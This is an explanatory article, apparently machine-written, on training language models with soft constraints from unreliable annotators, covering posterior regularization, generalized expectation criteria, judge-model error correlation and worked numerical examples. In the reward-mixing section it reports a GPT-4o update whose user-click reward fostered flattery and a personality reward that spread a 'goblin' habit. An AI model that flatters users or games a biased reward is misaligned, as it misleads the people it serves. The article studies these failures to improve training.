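# Soft constraints from unreliable annotators as a way to shape model behaviour

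## What an unreliable annotator can still tell us

Soft constraints on averages can be used to train a statistical model when nobody can reliably label individual cases. For example, a developer with only a crude detector of bad answers may not know which of a language model's answers are bad, but may still know roughly how often the detector would flag an answer if all of them were good. The developer can then train the model with the soft constraint that the detector should flag at most, say, one answer in ten. Machine learning researchers developed the main versions of this idea between 2007 and 2010, under the names posterior regularization, generalized expectation criteria and learning from measurements. The idea has a new use in training language models, because the judgements that guide their training come from sources that are often wrong.

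An annotator here is any source of judgements about outputs, whether a person, a hand-written rule, a classifier or another model. Models now do much of the annotation. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most of the popular datasets for one common kind of preference training contain a strong language model's judgements of other models' outputs.

### Policies, rewards and the distance between models

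A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call the model under training a policy when they view it as a distribution over answers. If a policy answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, those two probabilities fully describe the policy for that prompt. The reference model is the model before preference training. Suppose it assigned "yes" a probability of 0.5.

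An expectation is an average in which each answer counts in proportion to its probability. A policy that writes 100 words with probability 0.7 and 400 words with probability 0.3 has an expected length of 190 words, although it never writes an answer of that length.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

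which is itself an expectation: the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of how much more likely each answer has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Going from the reference model's 50/50 to the policy's 90/10 gives 0.37 nats. Swap the two distributions and the formula gives 0.51, so the order matters.

A reward model learns from preference judgements to score answers. In the usual design, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first of two answers depends only on the gap between their scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$. That chance is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the first answer wins 73% of comparisons.

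Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these parts together. In the basic recipe that Lambert describes, developers first teach a model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for moving from 50/50 to 90/10 is 0.037 units of reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. *AlphaPO* (2025) describes how the reward can be written in terms of the optimal policy, as $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can train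 the policy directly on the pairs by raising the log-ratio of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one raises the modelled probability of the recorded preference from 50% to 53%.

By 2026, preference training is one of several training stages. Lambert describes recipes in which reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, uses a growing share of the computing power. When an answer can't be checked, training still depends on somebody's judgement of it.

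### How annotators fail

Some errors are slips, in which an annotator sees the same case again and decides differently. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. The median was about 5%, but the worst question reached 56%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the pairs were deliberately close in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the flips may reflect a preference for a position rather than chance. Slips average out over repeated trials, and a majority of 11 trials matched the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time.

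Asking an annotator the same question again does not correct bias, because a biased annotator tends to err in the same direction each time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judge models. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but were also the most swayed by the order of the answers. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time.

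The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that human annotators tend to prefer longer answers and fluent wrong ones, and that their standards drift over time. Not all annotators prefer longer answers, though. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 models, at least under the one set of instructions they used.

*Learning from Weak Labelers as Constraints* (Agrawal, Pukdee and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators that label some inputs and abstain on the rest, and measures each one's error only on the inputs it labels. A rule that labels 200 answers out of 1,000 and gets 20 of them wrong has an error rate of 10%, which is no evidence about the other 800. The lack of a label is more dangerous when it looks like approval, as it does with a detector that can only flag an output or leave it unflagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026)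 describes a judge model that caught about a fifth of the defects in an automated transaction agent. If such a judge flagged one output in ten, the true share of defects would be between 29% and 56%, depending on its exact error rates. The paper offers that range only as an order of magnitude, but concludes more firmly that a flag rate near zero from a judge this insensitive is no sign that the outputs are clean.

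Asking several annotators and taking a vote helps only as far as they err on different cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, checked ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt, against trusted labels. The correlation between the errors of two judges averaged 0.21. For $n$ judges with average correlation $\bar\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

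$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

which comes to about 3.5 for these ten. Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of one benchmark's pairs, yet their remaining errors correlated at 0.56, and by the same formula the three were worth 1.4 independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families provided only as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Better voting rules recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. It is not clear that using judges from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large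 Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another. Mixing strong and weak judges raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the three strongest judges alone still gave a more accurate majority vote.

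### What to do with the judgements

The most direct course is to copy them: treat each label as true and fit the model to all of them. Standard DPO does this with preference pairs, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the model can then overfit to the wrong ones. If every label has the same known chance $\epsilon$ of being the wrong way round, a variant called Robust DPO removes the resulting bias by replacing the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with

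$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{pair as recorded})-\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{pair reversed})}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

At $\epsilon=0.1$, the recorded pair gets a weight of 1.125 and the reversed pair gets a weight of −0.125. As $\epsilon$ approaches 0.5, the denominator goes to zero because the labels become pure noise.

A single $\epsilon$ for all cases accounts for random slips but not for bias, where the annotator is reliably wrong on some of them, and real labels do seem to have such bias. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, cites a statistical test on a large real-world dataset that rejected the assumption that errors are unrelated to the input. For preference data, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. It also reports that an error-detection tool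 marked as suspect 39% of the entries in HH-RLHF, a common set of human comparisons, though this is a software estimate and not a count of mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that people's inconsistencies correlate with how the prompt frames the question and with the type of content. If so, pooling more annotators may not remove them.

A developer can turn the annotator's judgement into a number and add it to the reward instead of copying it. Reward mixing means training on a weighted sum of several rewards, with weights the developer fixes in advance. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this can go wrong. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks were informative, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new reward and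 other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It began to withdraw the update three days after release.

An unnoticed bias can do the same on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In an internal audit, that reward favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets, and the habit spread to conversations in which no one had chosen the personality.

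Part of the problem is that a fixed penalty per flag pushes the policy to reduce flags just as strongly when the only ones left are the annotator's mistakes. If each flag lowers the reward by 0.2 units, cutting the flag rate from 5% to 4% raises the average reward by as much as cutting it from 40% to 39%.

The remaining option is to state only what should hold on average. Let a constraint feature $\phi$ score each output, for instance 1 if the annotator flags it and 0 if not. An expectation constraint puts a bound $b$ on the average of that score under the policy:

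$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi]\le b.$$

A constraint is soft if the policy may violate it, either up to a set amount, called the slack, or for a finite penalty. Hu and Xing (2023), in *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning*, connect such constraints with the older principle of maximum entropy, which chooses the most uncertain distribution among all those that reproduce a given set of averages. The annotator supplies only these averages. Agrawal and colleagues apply the idea to labels. They require the trained classifier to disagree with an annotator on at most a share $\eta$ of the cases the annotator labels, rather than to copy the labels, where $\eta$ is an upper limit on how often the annotator is wrong.

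### A running example

Suppose that half of a reference model's answers are bad. The annotator flags 70% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Good answers | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| All answers | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

This annotator is a poor guide to individual answers. It misjudges 200 of the 1,000, and a quarter of the answers it approves are bad. A model that copied its verdicts would also learn its errors.

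The flag rate is more dependable. If a share $\theta$ of the answers is bad, the expected flag rate is

$$0.7\,\theta+0.1\,(1-\theta)=0.1+0.6\,\theta.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to correct judge models' scores, with rates estimated from a small set of human labels. At $\theta=0.5$ the relation gives the 40% in the table. If the annotator errs independently from one answer to the next, a sample of 1,000 answers estimates that figure with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, even if we remain unsure about any particular answer.

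All this depends on the 70% and the 10% staying constant, which they may not, because training a policy changes the content being labelled. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which estimates rates of harmful content from a model's labels, shows that the correction is exact when the error rates are known, but inaccurate when the errors depend on the kind of content and a convenience validation sample misses this.

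Even if a model were perfect ($\theta=0$), the annotator would flag 10% of its answers by mistake. That suggests constraining the expected flag rate to at most 10%, or $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi]\le 0.1$. A stricter bound would require the model to give up good answers that the annotator wrongly flags, while a looser one would allow more flags than a perfect model would get.

The bound sets how many flags are acceptable but not which answers should change, so a training method needs another rule to choose them. What in each method's mathematics stops it from relying too much on the annotator?

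## Posterior regularization: projecting onto a set of acceptable distributions

In posterior regularization, the annotator's judgements define a set of acceptable distributions over outputs, and training pulls the model towards the nearest distribution in that set. The strength of the pull depends on a number for each constraint, called the multiplier, which one version of the method caps. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) describes the method in full.

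Posterior regularization was designed for problems where the training data include inputs $X$ but not the outputs $Y$, such as sentences without their grammatical labels. A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns probabilities $p_\theta(Y\mid X)$ to the missing outputs. Statisticians call this distribution the posterior, hence the method's name. For a language model, $X$ is the prompts and $Y$ is the answers.

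### The constraint set and the objective

The acceptable distributions are those that keep the average of the constraint feature within its bound:

$$Q=\{q:\ \mathbb{E}_q[\phi(X,Y)]\le b\}.$$

Most members of $Q$ are useless. If the constraint is that the annotator should flag at most 10% of answers, then a distribution that gives the same unflagged answer to every prompt belongs to $Q$. The method therefore looks only at the member closest to the model, and subtracts the distance to it from the ordinary training objective:

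$$J(\theta)=L(\theta)-\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_\theta(Y\mid X)\big).$$

Here $L(\theta)$ measures how well the parameters fit the ordinary training data, usually as a log-likelihood plus a term for prior beliefs about the parameters. A model that already satisfies the constraint is in $Q$, so the distance is zero and the constraint has no effect.

Copying labels is an extreme case of this objective. If $Q$ contains only the distribution that puts all its probability on one labelling, maximising $J$ is the same as supervised training on that labelling. Defining $Q$ by a bound on an average leaves the model much more freedom.

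A bound on an expectation is also easier to compute with than a rule about every case. One example in the 2010 paper is a tagger that should find at least one verb in each sentence. To enforce this strictly, the tagger would have to keep track, at every word, of whether a verb had already appeared, which its simple structure doesn't allow. To bound the expected number of verbs, it needs only the probabilities it already computes.

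### Finding the nearest distribution

The nearest member of $Q$ has a simple form. Take one prompt with possible answers $y$, attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ to the constraint, and attach another, $\gamma$, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise is then

$$\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p_\theta(y)}+\lambda\Big(\sum_y q(y)\phi(y)-b\Big)+\gamma\Big(\sum_y q(y)-1\Big).$$

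Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ to zero gives $\ln\big(q(y)/p_\theta(y)\big)+1+\lambda\phi(y)+\gamma=0$, and therefore

$$q^*(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}.$$

The projection multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends only on the annotator's score for that answer. Answers with the same score therefore keep their relative probabilities, and any answer to which the model gives zero probability stays at zero.

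Substituting $q^*$ back leaves a problem in $\lambda$ alone, known as the dual:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; -b\lambda-\ln Z(\lambda).$$

The slope of this function is $\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\phi]-b$, the amount by which the average exceeds the bound. A search therefore raises $\lambda$ until the average falls to $b$. If the model already meets the bound, $\lambda$ stays at zero. The dual has one unknown per constraint, rather than one per possible answer as in the original problem.

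In *Learning Tractable Word Alignment Models with Complex Constraints*, Graça, Ganchev and Taskar (2010) contrast this with an earlier parsing method that multiplied probabilities by a preset factor favouring short grammatical links. That factor still favours short links even when the model already has too many of them.

### The running example, solved

The annotator flags 40% of the reference model's answers, so $Z(\lambda)=0.6+0.4e^{-\lambda}$, and the flag rate after projection is

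$$\frac{0.4\,e^{-\lambda}}{0.6+0.4\,e^{-\lambda}}.$$

For a bound of 10%, this gives $e^{-\lambda}=1/6$, or $\lambda=\ln 6\approx 1.79$. Every flagged answer ends up with a quarter of its old probability, and every unflagged answer with one and a half times its old probability. The distance from the reference model is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}\approx 0.23\text{ nats}.$$

A developer could carry out this projection by sampling. From 1,000 answers, the developer would keep all 600 unflagged ones and a random sixth of the 400 flagged ones. About 667 answers would remain, and 10% of them would be flagged.

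The table compares several settings. The row with a price comes from a version of the method explained below.

| Setting | $\lambda$ | Flagged | KL (nats) | Actually bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| Bound 10%, with a price of 1 on violations | 1 | 20% | 0.09 | 37% |
| Bound 15% | 1.33 | 15% | 0.15 | 34% |
| Bound 10% | 1.79 | 10% | 0.23 | 31% |
| No flagged answers at all | unlimited | 0% | 0.51 | 25% |

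The last column shows that the projection can meet the bound and still leave many bad answers. The 10% bound is the flag rate of a perfect model, yet 31% of the projected answers are bad. The projection treats all unflagged answers alike, so it raises the probability of the bad ones the annotator misses. The annotator catches 70% of the reference model's bad answers but only 28% of those under $q^*$.

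### Slack with a limit and slack with a price

So far nothing limits $\lambda$. Suppose the annotator malfunctions and flags 90% of the reference model's answers. To meet a 15% bound, the projection would need $\lambda=\ln 51\approx 3.93$, compared with 1.33 when the annotator flagged 40%. A strict bound therefore changes the distribution most when the annotator disagrees most with the model's answers, which may well be when the annotator is wrong.

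Ganchev and colleagues offer two ways to soften the constraint. The first lets the average exceed $b$ by a slack $\xi$ of at most $\varepsilon$. With a single constraint, this only moves the bound, so a 10% bound with 5 percentage points of slack gives the same result as a 15% bound. This helps when the developer is unsure about $b$, but it doesn't limit how large the multiplier can grow.

The alternative is to allow any amount of slack and charge a price $\sigma$ for it:

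$$\min_{q,\;\xi\ge 0}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)+\sigma\xi\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_q[\phi]-b\le\xi.$$

The dual function stays the same, but $\lambda$ can now range only from 0 to $\sigma$, because $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the KL divergence grows as the bound is tightened. At a flag rate of 15%, lowering the rate by one more percentage point adds about 0.013 nats. With $\sigma=1$, the penalty for leaving that point in place is only 0.01, so the total is lower if the violation remains. In the running example, the added divergence and the penalty balance at $\lambda=1$, so the projection stops at a flag rate of 19.7%, well above the 10% bound.

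This cap defines exactly how far the annotator is trusted. The projection lowers the log-odds of a flagged answer against an unflagged one by exactly $\lambda$, so the annotator's flags can never shift them by more than $\sigma$. With $\sigma=1$, the odds fall by a factor of at most $e\approx 2.7$. If a flagged answer starts out 20 times as likely as an unflagged alternative, it remains at least seven times as likely after the projection. For the malfunctioning annotator that flags 90% of answers, the projection could lower the flag rate only to 77%.

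For a fixed model and annotator, choosing between a limit $\varepsilon$ on the constraint violation and a penalty with weight $\sigma$ is partly a matter of convenience. Ganchev and colleagues note that for every $\varepsilon$ there is a $\sigma$ that leads to the same parameters. The two differ once the model or the annotator changes. A fixed $\varepsilon$ caps the violation and lets the multiplier grow, whereas a fixed $\sigma$ caps the multiplier and lets the violation grow. Only the penalty protects against an annotator that has become much worse than the developer assumed.

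With several annotators, the effect of the penalty depends on how it combines their violations. If the developer applies a weight of $\sigma$ to the sum of the violations, each multiplier is capped separately at $\sigma$, and an answer that three annotators flag can lose up to $3\sigma$ in log-odds. If the weight applies only to the largest violation, the multipliers together can't exceed $\sigma$, so the same answer can lose at most $\sigma$. This shared cap seems the better choice for judge models whose errors tend to coincide.

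### Projecting, then refitting

The projection produces a distribution, but the model still has to learn it, and its parameters may not be able to express $q^*$ exactly. Ganchev and colleagues adapt expectation-maximization (EM), the standard algorithm for learning with missing outputs. Starting from the current parameters, it alternates two steps:

1. Project: find the $q$ in $Q$ that is closest to $p_\theta(Y\mid X)$.
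2. Refit: hold $q$ fixed and choose the $\theta$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p_\theta(X,Y)]$.

Posterior regularization differs from ordinary EM only in the first step, where EM uses $p_\theta(Y\mid X)$ itself instead of projecting it. The first step finds the best $q$ for the current parameters and the second finds the best parameters for that $q$, so $J$ never falls from one round to the next, although the algorithm can converge to a local optimum. With penalized slack, the only change is that the first step keeps $\lambda$ at or below $\sigma$.

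The refitting step above is for a generative model, which describes the inputs as well as the outputs. Such a model must also fit the unlabelled inputs, which can limit how closely it follows a bad constraint. A discriminative model, such as a language model answering prompts, describes only the outputs given the inputs. Its refitting step maximises $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p_\theta(Y\mid X)]$, plus the fit to any labelled data. In effect, the model trains on outputs drawn from $q$. If there are no labelled data and no prior on the parameters, every model inside $Q$ achieves the best possible score, and no other term in the objective counteracts the constraint.

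For this reason the cap on $\lambda$ can fail to limit the annotator's total effect. The cap applies separately to each projection from the current model. Suppose that $\sigma=1$ and that refitting reproduces $q$ exactly. The first round takes the flag rate from 40% to 19.7%. The second round then needs a multiplier of only 0.79 to reach 10%, which the cap permits. After two rounds the log-odds have moved by the full $\ln 6$, the same shift as without the cap. To limit the total, the developer has to project from a fixed reference model each time, or include enough other evidence in $L(\theta)$ to pull the model back.

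Work on language models often runs the loop only once. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, restate posterior regularization for consistency constraints, such as requiring a model to give equivalent answers to two phrasings of a question. According to their review, the most common approach is to sample answers, discard those that fail the check, and fine-tune the model on the rest. Their constraint feature is 0 for consistent answers and −1 for inconsistent ones. Its average must be at least 0, which rules out any inconsistent answers, so discarding all of them is the exact projection.

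In the running example, this is the last row of the table, where the multiplier is unlimited. Such filtering discards every answer the checker rejects, including those it rejects by mistake. To trust an unreliable checker less, a developer could instead keep a random fraction $e^{-\lambda}$ of the rejected answers.

Some methods replace the projection with a step that takes less computation. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) describes a method in which a model learns from principles for revising its answers. Posterior regularization would keep probability only on a few representative principles. In practice, the method samples many principles, clusters those with similar meanings and keeps one from each cluster. It doesn't compute a multiplier, so there is no cap to set.

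### Constraints that are only roughly true

The early experiments tested constraints that their designers knew to be false in some cases. In one, Ganchev and colleagues trained dependency parsers, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically, for Bulgarian and Spanish without using any correct parses in those languages. They took English sentences with their translations, used software to parse the English and match the words, and then copied the English links to the matched words in the translation. The parsing and the matching both produce errors, and many words have no counterpart in the other language.

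The constraint required the new parser to keep, on average, at least 90% of the links carried over to each sentence. If a sentence had ten such links, the expected number kept had to be at least nine, but training could determine which ones received lower probability. The researchers compared this with copying, in which they treated the carried-over links as correct, filled in any missing links at random and trained on the completed parses.

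With 10,000 training sentences, the constraint raised a discriminative parser's accuracy from 63.8% to 66.9% in Bulgarian and from 67.6% to 70.6% in Spanish. Accuracy is the share of words linked to the right parent in test sentences of up to ten words. A generative parser gained 1.3 percentage points in each language.

These gains are small compared with the gains from using the noisy links at all. Without any information from English, the generative parser reached at best 55.4% in Bulgarian and 41.7% in Spanish, while copying the links brought it to 66.5% and 68.2%. The gains also don't isolate the benefit of the 10% allowance, because the copying method had to guess the missing links as well.

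The researchers chose 90% by training parsers with different bounds on one part of the translated text and picking the bound whose parser preserved the most links on the other part. They did not estimate how often the links were wrong. This method needs no correct parses, but it rewards agreement with the annotator even when the annotator is wrong.

Word alignment is the task of linking each word in a sentence to its translation. An aligner trained with ordinary EM tends to link a rare word to several unrelated words, because this raises the likelihood of the few sentences that contain it. To prevent this, Graça and colleagues added the constraint that each word should have at most one link on average. This rule fits some language pairs better than others. In the hand-made alignments for their six pairs, between 86% and 98% of links were one-to-one.

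The researchers tested the constraint in both directions for each language pair, along with a second constraint that the two directions should agree. They compared precision, the share of proposed links that were correct, at settings where all the aligners found about the same share of the correct links. Both constraints improved precision by 10–15% over the same aligner without them. The constrained aligners also beat IBM Model 4, a more complex aligner widely used at the time, in nine of twelve tests. For rare words in English–French, precision rose by up to 50 percentage points, although the aligners found slightly fewer of those words' correct links.

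The one-link constraint overcorrected for the language pair where it held less often. For English–French, it raised the share of one-to-one links from 78% to 97.3%, close to the 98.1% in the hand-made alignments. For English–Portuguese, it raised the share from 84.7% to 95.8%, overshooting the correct figure of 90.8% by almost as much as the aligner had undershot it before. Graça and colleagues used no slack for this constraint, so nothing limited its multipliers.

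One English–French sentence pair shows both effects. The unconstrained aligner linked "met" to all of "séance est ouverte". With the constraint, the aligner correctly linked "séance" to "house", but it also lost the correct link between "met" and "est ouverte", where one English word corresponds to two French ones.

An accurate projection can also take a long time to compute. For the constraint that the two directions should agree, a stricter numerical tolerance increased training time from 14 minutes to more than four hours. It also raised the area under the precision–recall curve, a summary of alignment quality, from 70% to 85% in a test on 10,000 English–French sentences.

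Whether a rough constraint helps also depends on how much the model could learn without it. Ganchev and colleagues studied noun-phrase chunking, finding phrases such as "the old house" in a sentence. They trained two models together, one using each word and its part of speech, and the other using only the neighbouring words and their parts of speech. The constraint was that the two models should predict the same distribution of labels on unlabelled sentences. The table compares the pair with a single model trained only on the labelled sentences, using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of phrases found.

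| Labelled sentences | Single model | Two models with agreement constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| 20 | 79.4 | 84.2 |
| 50 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| 100 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| 200 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 500 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| 1,000 | 91.6 | 91.1 |

The constraint added 5 points with ten labelled sentences and subtracted 0.7 with 500. This is probably because neighbouring words don't always indicate the right label, so forcing the two models to agree introduces some error. That error is small compared with the errors of a model trained on ten sentences, but it matters once there are enough labels to do without the constraint. The losses are small, though, and were measured on only 500 test sentences.

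The weighting may have contributed. The researchers gave the unlabelled data the same total weight as the labelled data, so the constraint's influence grew with the number of labels. A developer who collects more trustworthy labels should probably lower the penalty $\sigma$ instead, so that the rough constraint has less influence.

Penalizing slack is also useful when nobody knows the right bound. In *Posterior Sparsity in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing*, Gillenwater, Ganchev and colleagues (2011) observed that a language uses only some of the possible types of grammatical link. Nouns rarely govern verbs, for instance. The number of types a language needs is hard to know in advance, so they penalized the parser for the first use of each type but not for further uses. Compared with ordinary EM, accuracy rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points over 12 languages, but it improved by at least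 one point in only nine of them.

### Estimating which constraints deserve trust

The same mathematics applies to beliefs about which model is right. Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012), in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*, begin by rewriting Bayes' rule as a minimisation. Given a prior $\pi(M)$ over models and some data $D$, the usual posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises

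$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)-\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(D\mid M)].$$

Their regularized Bayesian inference adds soft expectation constraints to this problem. The solution is the ordinary posterior times an exponential factor, just as $q^*$ is the model's distribution times one. If the penalty is $C$ per unit of violation, the multiplier again lies between 0 and $C$. Because the ordinary posterior stays fixed, the constraints' effect can't build up over repeated rounds as it can when a model is refitted.

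A shared cap, however, treats good and bad constraints alike. In *Robust RegBayes*, Mei, Zhu and Zhu (2014) give each human-supplied rule an on/off variable and infer from the data how likely the rule is to be reliable. A rule counts as more reliable if people agree on how far it holds and if it fits what the model finds in the data.

They tested this on topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. For each of four collections, they wrote one doubtful rule, such as that "human" and "gene" should belong to different topics. They asked 20 volunteers to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly they believed each rule. A plain version of the method satisfied each rule at a rate close to its average rating. Three rules had average ratings of 0.40 to 0.52, and the plain version satisfied them 39–57% of the time, while the robust version satisfied them only 7–9% of the time.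 The fourth rule had an average rating of 0.72, and the robust version satisfied it 95% of the time.

The effect on the quality of the topic models was small. The robust version predicted new text significantly better in two of the four collections, where it reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 1.4%.

The cap on the multipliers did not affect these results, because Mei and colleagues set it so high, at a value such as one million, that no multiplier reached it. All the protection came from the reliability estimates, which depend on the volunteers' ratings. If the volunteers had agreed on a false rule, only its poor fit to the data could have counted against it. A developer could use the estimates to screen out rules that look unreliable and a low cap to limit the damage from those that get through.

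### Predicting with the projection or with the model

After training, the developer can use the trained model $p_\theta$ directly, or project its predictions onto the constraint set once more and use the resulting distribution $q$. Ganchev and colleagues found that the extra projection tends to help when the constraint makes sense for the new data. In word alignment, where both sentences are available at test time, it always improved the results.

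The constraints can't always be applied at test time. The Bulgarian and Spanish parsers had to work on sentences without English translations, so there were no links from which to build a constraint, and the researchers used $p_\theta$ instead. They also used $p_\theta$ for a part-of-speech tagger whose constraints covered a whole corpus, because the right constraint strength might differ between training and test data and they did not want to tune it twice.

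For a language model, using $q$ would mean running the annotator on every answer before users see it. In the running example, the system would release every unflagged answer and one in six flagged ones, drawing a new answer whenever it withheld one. Using $p_\theta$ avoids this step, but the bound may not hold on new prompts. Ganchev and colleagues report that trained models with enough capacity usually come fairly close to satisfying their constraints on new data. They observed this in the small models of 2010, so a developer would still need to measure the flag rate on new prompts.

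## Generalized expectation criteria: penalising the model's own averages

Generalized expectation criteria do without the intermediate distribution $q$ and penalise the model itself when its average misses a target. McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria*, define such a criterion as any function that turns a model's expectation into a score, which training then adds to its objective. With a target $b$, a distance $D$ and a weight $w$, the objective is

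$$J(\theta)=L(\theta)-w\,D\big(b,\ \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi]\big).$$

The expectation is taken over unlabelled inputs and the model's own outputs. The distance is commonly either the squared gap, $\tfrac12(\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi]-b)^2$, or the KL divergence. The KL divergence suits a constraint feature that sorts outputs into categories. The target is then a share $b_k$ for each category, and the distance is $\sum_k b_k\ln(b_k/\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi_k])$.

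Both distances penalise averages above or below the target. If the target flag rate is 10% and the annotator flags only 5% of a model's answers, training will push the model to produce more flagged answers. A developer who wants only an upper limit needs a one-sided score, such as the smooth hinge that McCallum and colleagues also allow.

### The covariance gradient

The early papers use log-linear models, which score an output by a weighted sum of model features and turn the scores into probabilities:

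$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

A model feature $f_i$ might be 1 when a document contains the word "puck" and the label is hockey. Raising $\theta_i$ makes an output more likely if its value of $f_i$ is above average for that input:

$$\frac{\partial p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}=p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big(f_i(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[f_i]\big).$$

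Multiplying by $\phi$ and summing over outputs gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi]}{\partial\theta_i}=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi f_i]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[f_i]=\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,f_i),$$

taken for each input separately and then averaged. With the squared distance, the penalty therefore moves $\theta_i$ in proportion to $w\,(b-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi])\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,f_i)$. The gap sets the size of the step, and the covariance decides which parameters move.

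For a language model, the derivative of $\ln p_\theta$ replaces $f_i$, which gives the gradient of an ordinary reward that deducts $w(\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi]-b)$ for every flag. Reward mixing fixes that deduction in advance, whereas here it shrinks as the flag rate falls and reaches zero at the target.

The covariance also changes the weights of features that nobody supplied knowledge about. In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (2008), Druck, Mann and McCallum give the example of a constraint that documents containing "puck" are usually about hockey. If "goal" often occurs in the same documents, the constraint raises its weight as well. They compared this with a version that used only the labeled words. Learning weights for the other words too improved F1 significantly in eight of nine text-classification tasks, for instance from 0.64 to 0.70 on a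 set of messages from 20 newsgroups.

The same mechanism spreads an annotator's biases. If a detector of bad answers tends to flag long answers, the covariance will reduce whatever makes answers long, even in answers that didn't need to change.

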